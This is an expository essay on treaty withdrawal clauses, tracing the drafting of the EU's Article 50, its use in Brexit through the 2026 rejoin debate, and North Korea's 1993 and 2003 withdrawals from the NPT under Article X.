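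Ganderson and colleagues coded separately whether delegates wanted an exit clause and whether they wanted it to favour the Union or the departing state. Their data cover 47 amendments and 42 speeches, counted as 190 interventions by 123 delegates because many delegates signed the same text. Only 37 delegates asked to delete the article. None was British or Danish, but nine came from formerly communist candidate countries, which counts against the view that the newcomers demanded an exit right. Of the amendments, 86 percent favoured the Union over the departing state. Delegates from the candidate countries generally accepted an exit right and wanted the Union to control how a state used it.

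Ganderson and colleagues conclude that the clause was a safety valve, meant to show that membership was voluntary and to let unwilling members leave without disrupting the rest. They credit the initiative to convinced pro-Europeans in the established member states, above all Giscard, while Huysmans gives the decisive role to the candidate countries. The documents support Ganderson and colleagues on this point, because Duff and Lamassoure had proposed a clause months before the candidates' delegates defended it in the plenary. Reassuring the candidates may have become a reason to keep it.

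The 37 deletions were far from independent, however, because 22 delegates signed one joint proposal from the centre-right group. Delegates who liked the Praesidium's draft had little reason to amend it, so the 86 percent figure probably overstates the share of delegates who wanted the Union to have more control.

Under the finished clause, the departing state alone decides whether to leave and when to give notice. It needs no reason, and it will be out after two years even if the two sides haven't agreed on terms. The Union has the stronger position in the negotiations, because the departing state takes no part in the other members' discussions and needs all of them to agree to any extension. Hain therefore secured a right to leave without permission, though the federalists got much of the procedure they wanted.

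### What the drafters said later

Franklin Dehousse, who advised Dehaene and the Belgian representatives at the convention, remembers the clause as part of a bargain. In the Egmont Institute's *Can the British Brexit notification be withdrawn?*, he writes that Britain wanted to remove the words "ever closer union" from the treaties. Most other governments refused, and the exit clause became the alternative. The British insisted on a guaranteed way out, which led to the two-year limit. Governments that feared instability could accept the limit because it would also stop the talks from dragging on, and the unanimity rule for extensions would prevent a departing state from stalling.

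Others gave different accounts. Amato said in 2016, "I wrote Article 50", and explained that it was meant to stop the British from complaining that they had no way out, according to *Father of EU divorce clause demands tough stance on British exit*. Kerr also claimed to have invented the mechanism. In The Independent's *Article 50 was designed for European dictators, not the UK*, Kerr recalled thinking of an authoritarian government that would leave in anger after the Union had suspended its rights. At the time, European leaders were worried about the Austrian far-right politician Jörg Haider. But Kerr said he had also wanted to answer British Eurosceptics. In 2019, Giscard attributed the clause to a campaign in the American press that had portrayed the Union as a prison.

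Gisela Stuart, a British member of the Praesidium who later campaigned for Brexit, said in AFP's *50 shades of controversy* (2017) that the article began as a way to expel any state that failed to ratify the constitution within two years. Such a threat did exist, but the convention's leaders dropped it, as Castle (2003) reported in *Threat to expel Eurosceptics fails*. The threat concerned ratification, whereas the exit article had dealt with voluntary withdrawal since the first outline, so Stuart may have confused the two.

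Most of these recollections date from after the 2016 referendum, when the drafters had reason to distance themselves from the result. Statements from the drafting period are better evidence, and they support the explanation about Eurosceptics and the fear of being trapped. Giscard said in November 2002 that the Union would "never be a prison", and Dehaene told *Le Monde* the following April that not being locked in could matter psychologically in countries with a Eurosceptic tendency. Kerr's explanation about a dictator is compatible with this, since the draft exit article came straight after the one on suspending a member's rights.

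The drafters also disagree about whether they expected anyone to use the clause. Kerr did not think Britain would, and Amato compared the clause to a fire extinguisher that should never be needed. Dehousse finds this hard to believe, and recalls that Dehaene and others thought a departure quite plausible and spent a lot of time balancing the text. De Vries, who had expected the clause to embolden populists, told AFP that the British referendum debate "rather proved my point". But Ganderson and colleagues find no evidence that the clause inspired the vote to leave.

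## How Article 50 worked in Brexit

On 23 June 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, and in January 2020 it became the first member state to leave under Article 50. The article's five paragraphs, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, largely keep the convention's wording. The first lets a state decide to withdraw under its own constitutional rules. The second covers the notice and the withdrawal agreement. The third sets a two-year limit, which can be extended only if the departing state also consents. The fourth excludes that state from the other members' discussions, and the fifth requires it to reapply as a new applicant if it wants to return.

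### The decision and the notice

The referendum was advisory, as Tobler and Beglinger note in *The Development of European Integration* (2017), so someone still had to make the decision in law. The government believed ministers could do so alone under the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the monarch's name, which include making and ending treaties. Gina Miller, an investment manager, challenged this in court.

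In January 2017 the Supreme Court ruled for Miller by eight votes to three. Parliament had made European law part of British law through a 1972 act, and leaving would remove rights that people held under that act. The majority held that ministers could not remove those rights without Parliament's authority. The dissenting judges thought the act gave effect to European law only while Britain was a member, so it did not limit ministers' power to withdraw. The whole court agreed that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had no veto.

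Both sides in the Miller case accepted that Britain could not take back its notice, and the court proceeded on that basis without deciding the point. The assumption later turned out to be wrong, but it helped Miller because it meant that the notice alone would eventually destroy the rights in question.

The ruling changed who took the decision but had little effect on the outcome. The House of Commons passed a two-clause bill without conditions by 494 votes to 122, and Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice on 29 March 2017.

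Britain gave notice nine months after the referendum. The other 27 governments had refused to negotiate before then, so Britain could not explore possible terms first. Its one real advantage was that it could choose when to start the two-year negotiating period. May gave that up in October 2016, when she announced that Britain would give notice by the end of March. The cabinet had not yet agreed on what relationship it wanted. An early general election then took up two of the first three months after the notice, and May's party lost its majority.

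### Talks on the Union's terms

The European Council adopted its negotiating guidelines on 29 April 2017, and the European Commission negotiated for the Union through Michel Barnier, a former French foreign minister. The guidelines divided the talks into two phases. The first covered the rights of EU citizens in Britain and British citizens in the EU, Britain's unpaid financial commitments and the Irish border. The 27 remaining member states would discuss trade only after they judged that there had been "sufficient progress" in the first phase.

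Article 50 does not prescribe this order. Under it, the withdrawal agreement should take account of "the framework for its future relationship with the Union", which British ministers read as a reason to negotiate everything together. But it also gives the European Council the power to set the guidelines. The law firm CMS observed in *Brexit (4): the Article 50 process* that the procedure would suit a state that wanted no new relationship with the Union. Britain wanted one, but had to agree a financial settlement before it knew the terms of that relationship.

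The exclusion rule applied only to Brexit. Britain kept its seat and vote on all other business, and remained bound by all the Union's laws. The other 27 leaders met separately to discuss Brexit. At a summit in April 2019, May spoke to them about a delay and then left the room while they decided on its length over dinner. Because Britain was not there, the 27 could settle their differences privately and present a single position. British ministers toured the national capitals seeking a more sympathetic hearing and were usually referred back to Barnier.

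### The clock and the extensions

The two years were due to end on 29 March 2019. The negotiators finished a withdrawal agreement in November 2018, and the leaders of the other 27 members endorsed it that month. It included a transition period in which Britain would follow the Union's rules after leaving. A European Parliament briefing, EPRS's *Article 50 TEU* (2016), had suggested such temporary arrangements for rights that would otherwise lapse on the day of departure. The House of Commons rejected the agreement by 432 votes to 202 in January 2019, by 391 to 242 on 12 March and, in a shortened form, by 344 to 286 on 29 March. Britain therefore needed more time, and the other members extended the two-year period three times.

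| Decision | Date Britain asked for | New exit date | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2019 | 30 June 2019 | 12 April 2019, or 22 May if the Commons approved the agreement within a week | No changes to the agreement |
| 11 April 2019 | 30 June 2019 | 31 October 2019, or earlier on ratification | Britain to hold European Parliament elections in May or leave on 1 June |
| 29 October 2019 | 31 January 2020 | 31 January 2020, or earlier on ratification | No further changes to the agreement |

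Extensions needed unanimous approval, so every government could influence the date. In April 2019 Donald Tusk, the European Council's president, suggested a delay of up to a year. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted a much shorter one, and the governments compromised on 31 October.

Boris Johnson, who replaced Theresa May as prime minister in July 2019, promised to leave on 31 October with or without a deal. In September, Parliament passed a law that required him to request an extension unless it had approved a deal or leaving without one. Johnson agreed a revised deal in October, sent the request unsigned when Parliament withheld its approval, and won a large majority in the December election. Britain left at 11 p.m. on 31 January 2020, which was midnight in Brussels, and the transition lasted until the end of the year.

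### Who gives way at a deadline

The default under Article 50 is departure without a deal, so the side that would lose more from that outcome should make larger concessions as the deadline approaches.

Suppose that without a deal the departing state would lose 60 and the Union would lose 20. They are negotiating a payment from the state to the Union, and this payment represents all the disputed terms. To get a deal, the state would pay the Union up to 60, and the Union would pay the state up to 20. If they split the difference between these limits, the state pays the Union 20, because the state has more to lose. If each side would lose 40 without a deal, the payment would be zero.

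As the deadline approaches, these losses seem more likely. A year ahead, both sides might put the chance of failure at 10 percent, so the state's expected loss is 6 and the Union's is 2. A week ahead, they might put it at 50 percent, which raises the expected losses to 30 and 10. The gap has grown from 4 to 20, and the state is under much more pressure to settle.

Britain also stood to lose more than the rest of the EU if it left without a deal. In November 2018 the British government estimated that a no-deal exit would make the country's economy 7.7 percent smaller in the long run than if it stayed. The International Monetary Fund had put the loss to the other 27 members at no more than 1.5 percent. Ireland, which traded heavily with Britain, was far more exposed than the rest.

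The order of the talks shows that the Union was the stronger side. David Davis, the British minister in charge, had predicted "the row of the summer" over it, but he accepted the Union's order on the first day, 19 June 2017. Britain conceded because it needed the second phase more than the Union did, not because of the deadline, which was still 21 months away.

Ireland and Northern Ireland share a land border without checks, which all sides wanted to keep open because it underpinned the peace settlement of 1998. If Britain left the EU's customs union and single market, someone would have to check goods somewhere. In February 2018 the EU proposed that Northern Ireland alone should stay under its customs and product rules. Theresa May replied that no British prime minister could ever agree to that. The deal of November 2018 instead kept the whole United Kingdom in a customs union with the EU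 until something better replaced it. This arrangement, known as the backstop, was a concession by the EU, which had not wanted to give all of Britain tariff-free access in return for so little.

The backstop failed in Parliament partly because it had no withdrawal clause. The Attorney General, Geoffrey Cox, advised in March 2019 that Britain would have "no internationally lawful means" of leaving it without the Union's agreement. Many Conservatives, who already regarded the EU treaties as a trap, saw the backstop as another and would not accept it.

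Both sides made concessions in October 2019, but Britain conceded more on the issue that mattered most to it. Two weeks before the deadline, Johnson accepted a border for goods between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, much like the one May had rejected. In return, the Union reopened an agreement it had repeatedly declared closed and let the Northern Ireland Assembly vote every four years on whether to keep the main trade rules. In the first vote, in December 2024, the assembly kept them by 48 votes to 36.

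The three extensions fit the theory least well, because a Union that gained from the deadline should have let it approach and waited for Britain to give in. The Union postponed it because no deal would have hurt Ireland badly and nobody wanted the blame. May had also already conceded what the Union had asked for and could not get it through Parliament, so more pressure on her government would have achieved little. Each extension made the next deadline less frightening. The unanimity rule let the Union choose the dates and conditions, but it did not produce a majority in Parliament for the deal.

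The theory fit events better in 2020, when the two sides negotiated a trade agreement under a new deadline, the end of the transition period. They finished on 24 December, a week before the deadline. British negotiators first demanded 80 percent of the value of the fish that European boats caught in British waters, but accepted 25 percent, phased in over five and a half years. The Union dropped its demand that Britain follow future EU rules on state subsidies. The agreement has an ordinary withdrawal clause that requires twelve months' notice.

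Besides bargaining strength, Britain's own divisions probably affected the outcome. The other 27 member states agreed on their aims within weeks of the notice, while British ministers were still arguing about theirs more than a year later. With only one case, it is hard to tell how much Britain lost through the design of Article 50 and how much through these divisions.

### Taking back the notice

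Article 50 does not say whether a state can revoke its notice of withdrawal. *Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union*, a fact sheet from the Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), called the notice "a point of no return" that a state could not reverse on its own. A group of mostly Scottish politicians doubted this, and in December 2017 they asked a court in Edinburgh for a ruling. The British government replied that the question was hypothetical, because it did not intend to revoke the notice. The Scottish court disagreed and referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered it in *Wightman and Others v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2018).

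By then the Commission and the Council had softened their position and accepted that Britain could revoke its notice, but only with the European Council's unanimous consent. Otherwise, they argued, states would abuse the procedure. A state could negotiate for as long as it liked by revoking its notice just before the two years ran out and immediately giving a new one. It could also threaten to revoke whenever it disliked the terms on offer.

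The court ruled on 10 December 2018 that Britain could revoke its notice unilaterally. Article 50 has a state notify the European Council of its "intention" to withdraw, and the court reasoned that an intention is neither final nor irrevocable. Because a state alone decides whether to leave, it must also be free to decide alone to stay. The Union cannot force a country to join, so it cannot force one out, as it could if the other members were able to veto a revocation. The judges also considered how a withdrawal would affect the rights of citizens across the Union. They found support in the Vienna Convention's rule on revocation and in the drafting history, since the 2003 convention had rejected amendments designed to prevent abuse or make leaving harder.

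The court set limits on revocation. The state must revoke before the withdrawal agreement comes into force or, if there is none, before the two years and any extension run out. It must decide through a democratic process that follows its own constitutional rules, and then inform the European Council in writing. The revocation must be "unequivocal and unconditional", which means that the state confirms its membership on unchanged terms and the withdrawal procedure ends.

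Six days before the judgment, the court's adviser, the Advocate General, had recommended also requiring that the revocation not be abusive, according to vLex's *Wightman v Secretary of State*. The judges left out this condition, which gave the departing state more discretion than the Advocate General had proposed, as Garner points out in *Case C-621/18, Wightman v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union*. *Ten months later*, a commentary published by Maastricht University ten months after the judgment, still maintained that the Commission and the Council had been right.

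The concern about repeated notices had some merit. A government could revoke unconditionally, wait a few months and notify again, and it would be hard to prove in court that it had never meant to stay. But the government would first have to tell voters who wanted to leave that the country was staying, and few governments could survive that.

The argument about threats is weaker. In the numerical example, suppose that revoking would do the departing state's government political harm of 30. It would then refuse any terms that harmed it by more than 30, whereas without the option to revoke it might have accepted harm of up to 60. The option improves its position, but a threat to stay works only against members that want the state to leave, and in 2018 most of the 27 would have welcomed it if Britain had changed its mind.

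Britain never used the power. In March 2019 more than six million people signed a petition to revoke the notice, but the Commons voted 293 to 184 against revoking it even as a last resort to avoid leaving without a deal. The ruling may still have affected the politics. It gave members of Parliament who wanted to stay in the Union a reason to vote against May's deal and hold out for a second referendum. It also let May warn Conservative rebels that the alternative to the deal might be no Brexit.

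### Whether other countries wanted to follow

After the referendum, many people expected other members to leave. None has given notice, and support for leaving soon fell. Surveys by the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German research institute, found that the share of people across the Union who would vote to stay rose from 57 percent in March 2016 to 62 percent in August. The referendum is a likely cause because the surveys were only five months apart. Britain had not yet given notice, so people were reacting to the political turmoil there.

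The decline continued. In the European Social Survey, the share who would vote to leave fell from 28.6 percent in 2016–17 to 15.4 percent in 2020–22 in Finland, from 23 to 13.5 percent in the Netherlands, and from 24.3 to 16 percent in France. This drop cannot be attributed to Brexit alone, because the pandemic, the Union's joint recovery fund and, for the latest interviews, Russia's invasion of Ukraine came in the same period.

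The political scientist Stefanie Walter looked for a more direct link in *Brexit Domino?* (2021), using surveys of more than 50,000 people in the other 27 countries during the negotiations. Expecting Britain to do well outside the Union made people more willing for their own country to leave, and expecting it to do badly deterred them. Deterrence was the stronger effect because the talks were going badly for Britain. The link may partly reflect existing opinions, since people who already dislike the Union tend to be optimistic about Brexit.

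Walter also described the dilemma this creates for the remaining members. Generous terms preserve trade with the departing state but make leaving look attractive, while harsh terms discourage others from leaving but also reduce the remaining members' trade. Fear that others would follow may therefore have made the 27 more willing to risk a breakdown than one would expect from their trade figures alone.

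Several parties dropped their calls for withdrawal or for a referendum on it. In 2017 Marine Le Pen promised French voters a referendum on membership, but she had dropped the idea by the 2022 election. The Sweden Democrats stopped calling for withdrawal in 2019. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders still promised a referendum in 2023 but gave it up to form a coalition. Alternative for Germany, by contrast, called in its 2025 manifesto for Germany to leave and for a looser association to replace the Union, and it came second with 20.8 percent of the vote. The other parties remained hostile to much of what the Union does, and some probably found that they could win more power by keeping their countries in the Union and changing it from inside.

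### The economic cost

Most economists think Brexit has made Britain poorer, but they disagree about how much. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, expects long-run productivity to be 4 percent lower than if Britain had stayed, according to EconoTimes' *UK's Burnham Pursues EU Deals as Wider Choices Move to Next Parliament* (2026). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), estimate that Brexit had reduced total output by 6 to 8 percent by 2025.

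Bloom and colleagues used two methods. The first compared Britain's growth since 2016 with that of similar economies and gave the higher estimate. The second used a large survey of businesses to compare British firms that were more and less exposed to Brexit, and gave the lower estimate. Britain may have fallen behind other economies for reasons besides Brexit, such as its dependence on imported gas when prices rose in 2022, and the strong growth of the United States makes almost any European country look weak by comparison. Comparing firms avoids some of these problems but can miss effects that hit every firm alike.

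The two estimates are closer than they look, because the 4 percent figure covers only productivity. Bloom and colleagues attribute about half of their total, or 3 to 4 percent, to lower productivity and the other half to lower employment.

Some of the damage came from the process of leaving. Bloom and colleagues find that investment weakened well before any trade barrier existed, because firms did not know what the terms would be and managers spent time preparing for outcomes that never happened. The repeated deadlines of 2019 added to these problems. A notice period gives people time to prepare, but that time is much less useful when they don't know the terms.

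### Return as a new applicant

Until it left, Britain could have cancelled its departure and kept its existing terms, which included a large rebate on its budget contribution and the right to stay out of the euro and the passport-free Schengen area. After leaving, it could rejoin only by applying as a new member. Any member government could veto the application, and Britain would have no guarantee of getting its old terms back.

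By late 2026, rejoining the EU had become a live question. The *Polling tracker* kept by the campaign group Stay European shows that support for rejoining in YouGov's polls fell to 47 percent in the spring of 2021, rose to about 60 percent in 2023 and has changed little since. These figures exclude people who answered "don't know".

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, ended a decade of official silence by calling Brexit a failure and including EU membership among the options for the future. He is still bound by the governing Labour Party's pledge not to rejoin the customs union or the single market before the next election, which must be held by 2029, according to ABC News' *Burnham reignites Britain's divisive Brexit debate* (2026). In November he told the Commons that it would be "unthinkable" to rejoin without a referendum, as Mahmood reports in *Andy Burnham says it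 would be 'unthinkable' to rejoin EU without referendum* (2026).

The government has so far pursued smaller deals. A summit in Brussels on 20 November produced agreements on food trade, emissions trading and work permits for young people. Burnham said they could add 0.5 percent to the economy, a small fraction of the estimated loss. In exchange, Britain must follow some European rules that it no longer helps write (ABC News, *UK, EU agree deals on trade and youth movement, reshaping post-Brexit relationship*, 2026).

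Andrew Duff, who made the first proposal for an exit clause in 2002, now argues in *Options for Britain* (2026) that Britain will have to choose between full membership and the present arrangement, because no form of association would suit both sides. Others doubt that Prime Minister Andy Burnham will pursue the issue. In *Burnham Goes Cold on Rejoining the EU*, Hughes (2026) accuses him of backtracking since September, when he promised to set out the options around the time of the summit. Opponents are already organizing. Franklin reports in *Andy Burnham is trapped by his own Rejoin agenda* (2026) that a senior figure from the 2016 Leave campaign now runs a campaign called Stay Out.

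The lead for rejoining the EU in the polls may disappear once terms are negotiated. New members must commit to adopting the euro eventually, although Sweden has put it off for three decades without penalty. An experiment described in YouGov's *Rejoin referendum* found that having to join the euro, or losing Britain's old rebate, substantially changes how many people would vote to rejoin.

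## North Korea and the supreme-interests clause of the NPT

Article X(1) of the NPT requires a very grave reason for leaving and allows only three months to arrange it, whereas Article 50 requires no reason and allows two years. The NPT lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals for the time being. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting with which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and in 1993 became the first member to give notice of withdrawal. It suspended that notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, but in 2003 it declared that it was leaving after all.

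### The wording and its origin

The first sentence of the clause gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it "decides" that certain conditions are met, which leaves the judgment to the departing state. There must have been "extraordinary events", so a change of mind about the treaty is not enough. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, the spread of nuclear weapons, which would rule out a trade embargo or an ordinary border dispute. They must also have jeopardized the country's supreme interests, a phrase that suggests its survival or basic security.

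Under Article X(1), a withdrawing state must notify the United Nations Security Council and every other party three months before it leaves. It must also describe the events that it "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests".

Most of this language comes from the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those underground. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, describe the origins of the language in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). The British and Americans brought a draft to Moscow that listed specific grounds for leaving the test ban. These included another party breaking the treaty and a country outside it testing a weapon in a way that endangered the departing state.

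American negotiators feared that the Senate would reject a test ban treaty that the United States could not leave if China stayed outside it and began testing, as China did in 1964. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, thought any state could drop a treaty that had come to threaten its supreme interests, and did not want the text to hint at China. The negotiators compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events", which covered Chinese tests without mentioning them. They also dropped a provision that would have let a state that wanted to leave call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation.

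The NPT added requirements that a departing state notify the Security Council as well as the other parties, and that its notice describe the events behind its decision. In February 1968 Brazil objected that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in withdrawals from treaties. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that it would do so more effectively if the departing state gave it the reasons directly. Brazil also asked for more grounds for withdrawal, but few delegations supported this.

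### Who judges the reasons

Article X requires a withdrawing state to give its reasons, and Bunn and Timerbaev infer from this that the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether those reasons are adequate. In their view, a state with inadequate reasons has no right to leave, and the Council may delay or prevent a withdrawal that threatens the peace. They quote an Egyptian delegate who said that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power".

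The law professor Daniel Joyner, in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2012), considers the clause self-judging because the words "if it decides" and "it regards" make the departing state's own view the test. The only limit he sees is the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, so the state's reasons must be sincere. Others may criticize the decision but may not overrule it. A standard history of the NPT by the diplomat Mohamed Shaker, which Joyner cites, reaches the same conclusion. The United States also conceded in 2007 that the treaty gives no one the power to stop a state from withdrawing for "frivolous or improper" reasons.

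Joyner has the stronger case on the text, and Bunn and Timerbaev's own history tends to support it. Egypt's delegate spoke in March 1966, before the two superpowers had agreed on their draft. The negotiators of 1963 considered having states assess withdrawals collectively but left this out. In 1968 the American and Soviet delegates spoke of informing the Council, and neither proposed that it vote on a state's reasons.

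The Council does not need such a vote, because the United Nations Charter already lets it act against any threat to the peace. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Kirgis (2003) pointed out that the Council could impose sanctions even if a state had fully complied with Article X. Bunn and Timerbaev also trace the Council's power to the Charter, so the remaining disagreement is fairly narrow. It is about whether inadequate reasons invalidate the withdrawal itself, and the treaty names nobody who could rule on that. The same gap weakens Joyner's good-faith limit because, as Kirgis noted, the NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a state has acted in good faith.

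### The notice of 1993

North Korea joined the NPT because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with nuclear reactors. It had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA but did not sign one until January 1992. By then the United States had announced the withdrawal of its nuclear weapons from South Korea and cancelled that year's Team Spirit, a large joint exercise with the South Korean army.

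In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material. It declared that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1990, according to a briefing that Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, later gave the Security Council. Plutonium builds up in reactor fuel and can form the core of a bomb once a reprocessing plant has separated it. Inspectors found evidence that North Korea had probably separated more than it declared. They asked to examine two waste sites that might settle the question, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a "special inspection", a power the agency had not used before.

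Ten years later, North Korea's state news agency said that the two sites were military bases and that the IAEA was acting on American intelligence (KCNA, 2003). The IAEA had relied on American satellite pictures, but that did not explain the discrepancy in the plutonium figures.

On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal, citing the resumption of the Team Spirit military exercise and the inspectors' alleged lack of impartiality. Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's depositaries, issued a joint statement on 1 April. Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993) forwarded it to the disarmament conference in Geneva in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General of the Conference*. The three governments said they "question whether" North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty and urged it to retract the notice, but they did not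 declare the notice invalid.

On 11 May the Security Council adopted resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, but threatened no penalty. China would not accept anything stronger and wanted the United States to negotiate with North Korea.

North Korea's notice led the United States to negotiate. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the two governments published a joint statement. The United States gave assurances against the use or threat of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary. In Hirschman's terms, North Korea had used the threat of exit to gain a voice with the state it most wanted to talk to.

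After the suspension, North Korea and the IAEA still disagreed about inspections. North Korea claimed a "unique status" under which it had to let inspectors do little more than service their cameras and seals, while the IAEA insisted that the safeguards agreement still applied in full. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without inspectors present, which destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States seriously considered a military strike, until former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and defused the crisis.

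The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA supervision and agreed to remain a party to the NPT. A consortium led by the United States was to build two reactors less suited to making weapons material, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The freeze lasted eight years, during which North Korea produced no plutonium. But the IAEA was never able to verify the plutonium inventory that North Korea had declared in 1992.

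### Collapse and the announcement of 2003

The new reactors were due in 2003, but the consortium did not break ground until August 1997 and began pouring concrete only five years later. Support for the deal in Washington weakened after George W. Bush became president in 2001. In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans had admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant, although that does not prove how far the work had gone in 2002.

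The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea announced on 12 December 2002 that it would restart its frozen facilities. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* recounts that it then expelled the inspectors. They left on 31 December, while North Korea was still a party to the treaty. On 6 January the IAEA's board demanded that North Korea let them back in.

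North Korea answered on 10 January by declaring its withdrawal. In KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), it complained that the United States had placed it in an "axis of evil" and singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. It described the IAEA as a servant of American policy, denied any intention to make nuclear weapons, and promised that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would be peaceful. Its ambassador to the United Nations told reporters that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003).

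### Whether a state can revive an old notice

North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 and needed to serve only the last. Its best evidence was American conduct. The United States had agreed to a joint statement that described a suspension of the withdrawal, and KCNA quotes an American official who, in December 1993, expressed "understanding" of North Korea's unique status.

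There are good reasons to reject the argument. Article X(1) has no provision for suspending a notice, and the Vienna Convention, which is too recent to govern the NPT directly, provides only for revoking one. If a state could suspend its notice a day before it took effect, it could leave on one day's notice at any later time, and the other parties would lose the three months' notice the treaty promises them. The United States could not waive that protection for the other parties. North Korea had also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party, which suggests that it had revoked its notice.

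Bunn and Timerbaev add that if North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice, it had to justify leaving in 2003 with the reasons given in that notice, which were a military exercise held ten years earlier and the alleged bias of inspectors. They find both reasons plainly inadequate, because such exercises were routine and did not involve nuclear weapons.

This refutes North Korea's theory, but it does not settle whether the withdrawal was justified. If the old notice had lapsed, the announcement of January 2003 was a new notice and must be judged on the reasons given for it. Those reasons included the threat of a nuclear attack, based on press reports in March 2002 that American plans named North Korea among seven possible targets. A non-nuclear state that fears a nuclear strike has a much better claim to "extraordinary events" than one that objects to a military exercise. Bunn and Timerbaev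 dismiss the 2003 reasons with almost no argument. A stronger objection is that North Korea had helped to create the danger through its secret nuclear work.

### In the treaty or out of it

North Korea considered its withdrawal effective on 11 January 2003. Most other observers treated its announcement as a new notice that took effect after three months. Du Preez and Potter described this as the generally held view in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003), two days before the notice was due to take effect on 10 April. Joyner agrees, following the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada, who argued that a state that breaks the notice rules may owe reparation but still leaves the treaty. Similarly, states often fail to send the Security Council the reports that the UN Charter requires when they act in self-defence, but nobody concludes that they have lost the right to defend themselves.

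Kirgis thought this reasoning might support North Korea's date, since the clause is worded as a promise to give notice, not as a condition of leaving. The opposite view is that North Korea never left, because withdrawal requires both proper notice and adequate reasons. In 2005, G8 leaders implied that it was still a party when they urged it to return to "full compliance with the NPT".

The withdrawal date mattered because the safeguards agreement lasted only as long as North Korea's membership of the NPT. On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. *The crisis in North Korea* (Carlson 2003) attributes this step to the three-month rule, under which North Korea was still bound. The rule helped, but the board could also have relied on violations dating back to 1993. Two weeks later North Korea restarted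 the Yongbyon reactor. The common view is that this broke the safeguards agreement, but North Korea held that the agreement had already ended.

After 10 April, nobody with authority ruled on whether North Korea had left the treaty. The three depositaries could not agree, and the Security Council gave no guidance, as the Arms Control Association's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* reports. NPT members were about to meet in Geneva to prepare for their next review conference, and the chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, had to decide what to do with North Korea's name-plate. Either leaving it on the table or removing it would imply a position on whether North Korea was still a member. Molnár announced that he would not open a debate and would keep the plate "temporarily, in his custody", according to a record published by UNIDIR (2020), the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

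The chair of the 2005 review conference also set aside North Korea's nameplate. United Nations documents continued to list North Korea among the parties, with a note that its status was uncertain. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* gives several reasons for avoiding a decision on that status. If North Korea came back, there would be no official precedent for withdrawal. Recognizing the withdrawal would also force the other parties either to do nothing, which would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme as a member and then leave, or to punish North Korea for using a right that the treaty grants.

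During the 2026 review conference, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, Kim Song, complained that the United States and others were questioning his country's status. He declared that it "will not be bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty under any circumstances", as quoted in AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). Bernama's *N. Korea Not Bound by NPT Under Any Circumstances* (2026) also reports North Korea's claim that any attempt to impose the treaty's duties on it would be a "wanton violation" of international law. By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and probably had dozens of warheads.

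### What the clause changed

North Korea's weapons programme did not depend on Article X. The country had very probably hidden plutonium from the IAEA by 1992, and it expelled the inspectors before it announced its withdrawal. The White House spokesman called the announcement "secondary" to the violations that preceded it, in a briefing reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* (2003). North Korea already had the material for its first bombs in about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which had been unloaded in 1994 and stored at Yongbyon. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis as Pyongyang Vows To Avoid* (2003) records an estimate by a group of former Clinton officials that the rods held enough plutonium for five or six weapons. Once the seals were removed, breakout would take only months.

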